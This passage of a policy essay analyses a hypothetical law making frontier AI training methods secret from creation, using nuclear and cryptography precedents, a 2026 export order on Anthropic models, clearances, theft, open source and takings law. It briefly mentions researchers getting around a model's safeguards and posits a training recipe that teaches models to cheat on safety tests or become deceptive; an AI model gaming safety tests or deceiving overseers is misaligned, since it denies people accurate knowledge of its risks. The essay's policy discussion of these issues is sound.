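The House Committee on Government Operations recounts that Siegel's earlier company, Conductron, made radar-absorbing tiles for a military aircraft, and that the Air Force classified the tiles themselves. By June 1970 Conductron had 27,000 pounds of secret scrap waiting to be destroyed. The Air Force faced a bill of around $650,000 to dispose of the waste tiles at various sites, and melting them would have left a residue that made the furnace classified too. The Air Force solved the problem by declassifying the tiles that September. The secrecy order on the patent application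 lasted until 1975.

#### SILEX

The Australian company Silex Systems privately developed SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. An American enrichment company, USEC, began funding the work in 1996. The American and Australian governments then agreed on how to share and protect the technology, and in June 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of it as Restricted Data.

SILEX, a method of separating isotopes, is the clearest modern case of the United States classifying private research under the Atomic Energy Act. But it is an imperfect example of secrecy from birth, because the company had worked on it for years before the government classified it. The Energy Department lets research on new separation methods stay unclassified until a method looks practical, and SILEX seems to have reached that point.

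Silex Systems kept its business. It could continue its research in secure facilities and license the method to approved partners, but it could not publish the details or sell them freely. USEC ended its funding in 2003, General Electric took a license in 2006, and American regulators approved a commercial plant in 2012, which the partners never built. Weak demand for enriched uranium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 probably delayed the technology more than secrecy did. Physicists have estimated from public sources how SILEX might work, but its engineering details appear to have stayed secret so far, with no publicly known leak.

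### How well do these cases fit AI?

In all of these cases, officials had the most control over people who needed something from them. An enrichment company needs licensed material and an approved plant, and Davida and Nicolai needed patents, but Hellman needed only a journal or an audience. An AI laboratory that wants government contracts and permission to sell its models is somewhat like Silex Systems, while a professor with a new training method is much more like Hellman. A secrecy law for AI would have to work on both, and history gives little reason to expect it to work equally well on each.

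Secrecy also tended to spread from the dangerous parts of a subject to related work. In 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, suggested that scientists in other fields, including computing and lasers, might also accept government review before they published. That year a National Academy of Sciences panel advised the government to leave the great majority of university research unrestricted, and in 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a similar policy.

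Cryptography is the better comparison for AI methods, because its results are ideas that fit on a few pages, have civilian and military uses, and can be found by more than one person. But a new cipher needs very little hardware, while an AI method is most useful to someone with thousands of chips, so withholding the AI method might do more good. The NSA was also a leading expert in cryptography and could often recognize an important discovery because it had already made the same one. In AI, the companies are ahead of the government, so officials would have to depend on the companies to tell them which findings mattered.

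The nuclear cases are a better guide to the effects of secrecy on AI companies than on AI methods. They show that a private company can survive having its work classified, and that investors will sometimes keep funding it. But the government also regulated these companies and was an important source of their money. Their products had few buyers, and none of the companies had millions of customers already using a product based on the secret. A laser fusion company could wait years for officials to decide, while an AI company may replace its best model within months.

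These are only the cases that became public. A graduate student who quietly dropped a project after hearing about Meyer's letter would have left no record, and neither would a company that never started centrifuge research because it expected the government to stop it. Any secrets that officials successfully kept are missing too. Congress never gave the NSA the power that Inman wanted, so the failure of voluntary review does not prove that a compulsory law would have failed. Such a law might have kept more papers out of print, but Davida would very likely have challenged it in court.

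## What would the law do to private AI laboratories and researchers?

A born-secret law would make AI laboratories work much as defense contractors do, except that the secrets would be their own. The largest companies could probably adapt, though they might lose many of their foreign researchers. Adapting would be much harder for small companies, universities and open-source projects, and outsiders would have fewer ways to check whether the laboratories' models were safe. In return, the law would better protect the methods from theft, which is a real problem.

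### The first day

Suppose the law makes secret every unpublished method that substantially cuts the cost of training frontier AI, copies the nuclear rules on access, and takes effect on a Monday. A laboratory in San Francisco has 1,000 research staff and a chatbot with millions of users. The rule for ordering training texts is in its main code library, which any of the staff could open the Friday before.

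Under an AI law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, researchers at a private laboratory would need security clearances to see a secret technique. Under the Atomic Energy Act, investigators report on a person's character, associations and loyalty before officials decide whether to allow access, and even a cleared person may see only what the job requires. The laboratory would also need clearances for people who do no research. The technicians who maintain its servers can read what is on them, and its executives can't judge a deal over a method without knowing what the method is.

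The code would have to move to computers the government had approved for secret work, so an engineer could no longer fix a bug from home. The training run uses the ordering rule, so the data center would need approval too, even if a cloud company owned it.

Coding assistants would cause more trouble. Anthropic says that AI wrote more than 80 percent of its recent production code, according to *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. An assistant that reads secret code would have to run on approved computers. A big laboratory could install its own model on them, but a start-up that rents its assistant from a bigger rival would have to either send the rival its secrets or use a weaker model that it could install itself.

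Customers could keep using the chatbot as long as its answers didn't reveal a secret method. But a model trained on the laboratory's own code might explain the ordering rule to anyone who asked, so officials would probably want to test it first. They would also have to consider distillation, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as asking a model a massive number of questions and training another model on the answers. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities this way without learning how the laboratory produced them, so a law about methods might not cover distillation. A customer who wanted the weights on its own servers would have to wait until somebody decided whether the weights were secret.

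Laboratories and researchers would need permission to publish anything about a covered method, or to describe one in a conference talk or job interview. Companies already keep their most valuable methods secret, so the restriction would change little for those. It would affect companies more when they had a reason to publish, for example to warn other laboratories that a popular training method makes models deceptive.

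### Access permits

In 1954 the government had nuclear data that industry wanted. The Atomic Energy Commission created access permits, which let companies read Restricted Data with civilian uses, but not bomb designs. To get a permit, a company had to show that it might use the data in its business or, for more sensitive data, that it needed it. The company paid for its employees' clearances and followed the Commission's security rules. It also gave up any claim for damages if officials later put a secrecy order on an invention developed from the data.

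AI laboratories already have the data that the law would restrict, so they would need permits to access their own discoveries. If the permits weren't ready when the law took effect, research would have to stop. Congress would therefore probably give existing laboratories temporary permits and let their staff keep working while investigators vetted them. That would be sensible, but it would also favor the companies that officials recognized as frontier laboratories at the time.

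Congress would then have to decide who else could apply. A test of business need suits an established company better than a professor who wants to understand how models learn, or two founders with no product yet. Congress would also have to decide whether a permit covered only the holder's own secrets. The Commission shared data widely with permit holders because the government wanted a nuclear industry. AI companies would object strongly to a permit that let their rivals read their methods. But if each company could see only its own secrets, several might guard the same one without knowing that the others had it.

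The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) credits the 1954 Act with helping America innovate safely in nuclear technology under a central regulator, and recommends similarly clear federal rules for AI. This is a reasonable argument for clear rules but a weaker one for secrecy, because the 1954 Act helped companies by opening a field that the government had closed to them, while a born-secret AI law would close a field in which they already work freely.

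### Foreign researchers

Clearances normally go only to American citizens. Agencies can give a foreigner limited access to classified information for a compelling reason, such as rare expertise, but an AI laboratory would need that exception for much of its staff.

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* in April 2026 that foreign nationals make up "as much as half" of the research staff at frontier laboratories. He used the figure to argue against nationalizing the laboratories and gave no source for it. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that figures for individual companies are not public. It cites a July 2023 estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, but that group includes naturalized citizens and Americans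 who studied abroad.

The America First Policy Institute also says that more than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, and that "perhaps as much as 50%" of all the researchers are unvetted Chinese nationals. If both figures were right, nearly every foreign researcher could be Chinese. That is hard to believe without the underlying data, since the companies recruit from all over the world.

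As a rough illustration of the first year, if half of the San Francisco laboratory's 1,000 researchers are foreign nationals, which is Ball's upper figure, 500 people would lose access on the first day, and most of them couldn't apply for an ordinary clearance. The other 500 could apply. A top-secret clearance took around eight months on average in 2024 and 2025, though that may have changed since. If none of these applicants could work on secret methods while they waited, the laboratory would lose about 333 person-years of work. At the same share, as many as 2,500 of the roughly 5,000 technical staff that Scher and colleagues estimate for the top companies might be ineligible.

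An eight-month halt could cancel the laboratory's gain from secrecy. If training efficiency triples each year, the halt would set the laboratory back by about a factor of two in efficiency, as much as it would gain from a law that extended its lead from four months to a year. Temporary clearances would avoid most of this loss for staff who are citizens but might not help the half who are foreign.

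Foreign researchers barred from the work would also still know the methods. Some would move to other work at the same company, and some would leave the country. Just Security calls China the principal alternative destination for such people and notes that Beijing actively recruits them. The law could therefore send Chinese laboratories some of the people who invented the methods it was meant to keep from them.

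#### Vetting instead of exclusion

Congress could soften the rule by vetting people individually, regardless of nationality. Defense contractors and chip makers already use technology control plans, which set out who may use controlled technology and how the company will screen and monitor them. Just Security recommends that AI laboratories do the same and match the screening to the job. Laboratories would check most employees' immigration status and search for their names on government watch lists. Employees who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also have to answer questions about their travel, finances and foreign contacts. The few who could copy a model's raw weights or turn off its safeguards would face something close to a full security investigation.

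State law makes this harder. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the scope of the inquiry and let the person request the report. Tom Lyons, who works for a group that fights economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the job candidate. Federal agencies could do the checking themselves and give the laboratory only a recommendation. A national security memorandum of June 5, 2026, already directs them to help willing companies with vetting, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

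Individual vetting would suit AI much better than the nuclear rule does. Checking the background of someone who had spent most of her life in China would still be hard, and officials worry most about these researchers.

### The order of June 12, 2026

The government has already cut off a laboratory's foreign employees from two of its models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic couldn't immediately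 and reliably check users' nationality, it shut off both models for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. David Sacks said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but its claim is specific enough for others to check.

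#### The legal basis

The letter relied on two authorities, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies:

- section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
- section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows a license requirement when an item might reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

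The second authority fits the order poorly, because it concerns certain countries and the order applied to foreigners from every country. The department also had not previously treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought the department lacked this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

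Controls on weights would have a firmer legal basis. According to the Harvard Law Review, employees who work directly with the weights probably receive controlled technology, whereas a customer sees only the model's answers. Rozenshtein agrees that weights fit the law best, but warns that controlling them could exclude some of the researchers the company needs to fix a dangerous model.

#### How it ended

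On June 26, the department let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own in the same letter, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Officials lifted the remaining controls on June 30. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests.

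The order lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (2026) describes a 19-day shutdown, presumably because customers got Fable 5 back on July 1.

#### Models, not methods

This is the closest recent experience to a secrecy law, but the analogy is partial because the order covered two named models and not the methods behind them. A foreign engineer at Anthropic could not use Mythos 5 in mid-June, but the order did not stop her from discussing how the company had trained it or from working on its successor. The America First Policy Institute cites reports that a successor finished training in late June without any controls, and regards this as a loophole. A born-secret law would close it because the successor's new methods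 would be secret before the model had a name.

A secrecy law would also exclude more people than the export rules do. Under those rules, lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so an engineer with a green card could have kept using the models if Anthropic had been able to sort its users. A clearance that requires citizenship would exclude that engineer. The June order also went to one company, which could negotiate, and officials could end it with a letter. Under a statute, thousands of researchers would have to wait for clearances or declassification.

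The order shows how quickly an access rule can affect people it wasn't aimed at. The government wanted to exclude foreigners, but hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to check their internal tools and automated agents too, since a foreign contractor might be using a restricted model indirectly. A laboratory that had to keep uncleared staff away from secret code would face the same problem in its own systems, and might well lock out more people than the law required.

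### Protection from theft

Laboratories have good reason to want more security. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that a court convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. That autumn, federal prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. He pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*.

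The OpenAI engineer is a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident, so an order like the one in June would not have applied to him. A clearance rule would probably have kept him away from secret work, but it would also have excluded every innocent colleague with a green card, so his exclusion would be little evidence that the rule is good at finding spies. Citizens with clearances can also leak secrets, as the Teixeira case showed.

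OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have already advertised counterintelligence jobs, most paying between $200,000 and $500,000. But a company that spends heavily on security, and slows its researchers down in the process, may fall behind a rival that doesn't. A common legal standard would remove this disadvantage and let the government share what it knows about foreign spies with people cleared to hear it. This seems to be the best argument for the law from a laboratory's point of view. Congress could get much of the benefit, though, by requiring good locks and background checks, without making an outsider's discovery secret.

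A secrecy law would also reduce the pressure on laboratories to publish. Researchers build their reputations on papers, so a laboratory that forbids publication may have trouble hiring. If no American laboratory could publish a frontier method, none would lose recruits to a more open American competitor. Foreign laboratories could still offer researchers the chance to publish, and so could universities, in fields the law didn't cover.

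### Competition and investment

Compliance would be hardest for small companies. A laboratory with thousands of employees can build secure rooms and hire former intelligence officers, but a new company with ten people might spend its first year waiting for clearances. It couldn't start at all if its founders were foreign nationals whom the law excluded.

The government's handling of frontier models in 2026 gives some idea of how access might work. De Mooy reports that about 100 organizations had early access to restricted models by August, with no published rules for getting on the list. She worries that researchers and smaller firms will never be able to negotiate for a place. Secrecy permits would be much more valuable than early access to a product, because a company without one could not legally do frontier research even with its own staff.

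Permits would also let officials reward friends and punish critics. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes this argument about the current informal controls on releases. A president could approve one company's model and hold back its competitor's, and might do so in secret. The Center is a liberal group that distrusts Trump, but the danger exists under any president. The paper recommends judicial review and mandatory disclosure of any restriction. Judicial review would suit a permit system well, but full disclosure would be harder because explaining a restriction might reveal the method.

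The effect on investment is harder to predict. An investor without a clearance could not examine the secret that made a company valuable, and foreign investors might be unable to get access. The best buyer for a failing start-up might be a foreign company, which could no longer buy its technology. Nuclear ventures such as KMS and SILEX attracted private money despite secrecy, but they needed far less than AI laboratories do. Ball doubts that a government-run project could raise capital as widely around the world as private laboratories can. A secrecy law would leave the companies private, so it should reduce investment less than a government takeover would. The large laboratories might become more attractive to investors if the law kept new competitors out.

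### Universities and open-source projects

Several universities run separate laboratories for classified research, but such work is hard to do in an ordinary department, where foreign graduate students share offices and code with Americans and doctoral theses are supposed to be public. A professor who worked on efficient training would have to move her project to a secure building, leave out her foreign students, or choose another subject. Many would choose another subject, and the government would lose some of their discoveries. Laboratories would also have fewer recruits who already knew the field.

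Open-source projects would have no workable way to comply. Volunteers in many countries read one another's changes as soon as they are posted, so a contributor would disclose an improvement to a training program just by posting it. If the project closed its code to people without clearances, it would no longer be open source. Contributors in other countries could carry on without the Americans, who could still read the project's public code but would risk prosecution for improving it.

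A narrow definition would exempt most of this work, since few student projects or open-source changes greatly reduce the cost of frontier training. But researchers often can't tell in advance which changes will, and university lawyers may advise them to avoid even work that the law probably allows. In 1977, a Stanford lawyer's worries kept two graduate students from presenting their own cryptography papers.

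### Outside checks on safety

Outside testers can learn a lot about a model without knowing how a company trained it. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups test its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Much of that work could continue under a secrecy law. Testers would have more trouble finding out why a model behaved badly, because the answer often lies in its training. To study the training, they would need clearances, and the British institute would also need an agreement between the two governments, as the Atomic Energy Act requires before the United States shares nuclear secrets with an ally.

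Ball wants a network of private organizations to verify companies' safety claims, with groups such as METR and Apollo Research as early examples. A permit could let their staff read secret methods, but they would probably have to submit their findings to the government before publishing them. If the government blocked publication, the findings would be of some use to officials but very little use to the public.

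The public learned more about the June dispute than it would have under a secrecy law. Anthropic published an account of Amazon's report, named the models that could do the same thing and argued that the government had overreacted. If the technique for getting around the safeguards had been secret from creation, the company could have made its detailed argument only to cleared officials. Customers would have seen a product disappear and had little basis for judging why.

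Safety oversight has become more secretive even without such a law. De Mooy cites reports that the administration told the Commerce Department's AI testing center to stop publishing its assessments of models. The White House was also still keeping its framework for reviewing new models private in October, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* says some of this secrecy exists because early knowledge of a model's hacking abilities is strategically valuable to the government. The article also observes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods.

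#### Whistleblowers

Suppose an engineer at the San Francisco laboratory finds that a secret training recipe teaches models to cheat on safety tests, and her managers ignore her warning. If she told a reporter today, she might break a confidentiality agreement. Under a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, she might also commit a crime, since the insider offense doesn't require intent to harm the country.

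She could describe the cheating without revealing the recipe, but she would have to guess where officials would draw that line. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, but the attorney general's staff might not have clearances to hear the details. Congress would therefore need to name people she could safely tell, such as a cleared inspector general and certain congressional committees, and protect her job if she told them. Nuclear workers who report safety violations already have legal protection against retaliation.

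Cleared reporting channels would help an engineer whose complaint officials took seriously, but they would help much less if the engineer thought those officials were ignoring the danger, especially if the government depended on the model.

### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell its pesticides. The agency could use those data when it considered competitors' applications, and could disclose some of the data to the public.

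The Court's decision depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978, a statute guaranteed it for data that a company had marked as trade secrets, so disclosing such data submitted in those years, or using them to help a competitor, could be a taking. Monsanto had no such guarantee for data it submitted before 1972. From 1978, it knew that the agency might use or disclose its data, and submitted them anyway to sell pesticides.

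A trade secret is valuable because its owner can keep others from using it. Disclosure destroys that value, but classifying an AI method would keep others out even more firmly. The San Francisco laboratory could still use the ordering rule and sell access to its models, though it could no longer license the rule to a company without clearances. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court found no taking when a law stopped people from selling eagle feathers they already owned, because they could still keep, donate or display them. A laboratory with a permit would therefore probably lose a takings claim based on classification alone.

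A company would have a much better claim if it could no longer use its own method because officials refused it a permit. It would also have a good claim if the government gave the method to a rival or to a national AI project, since that is close to what happened to Monsanto. This is a reason to be careful about permits that let companies read one another's secrets.

Timing would matter too, because a laboratory that spent $100 million on a method before the law passed could argue that nobody had warned it. For later discoveries, the government would say that the laboratory knew the conditions and chose to do the research anyway. The Court limited that argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers, when it held that selling ordinary produce is not a special privilege that the government can grant in exchange for property. It distinguished *Monsanto*,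 which involved pesticides, as a case about hazardous substances. The government would certainly argue that frontier AI is hazardous too, and that *Monsanto* should therefore apply.

Even a company with a good claim usually couldn't use it to stop the law, because *Monsanto* held that an owner who can sue for compensation afterwards can't normally block the taking. The company would also have the same trouble proving its loss that inventors under secrecy orders have. Congress could make this easier with a special fund and judges who have security clearances. But a professor who had planned to give her method away might lose the paper that would have made her career, and she would have no lost sales to claim for.
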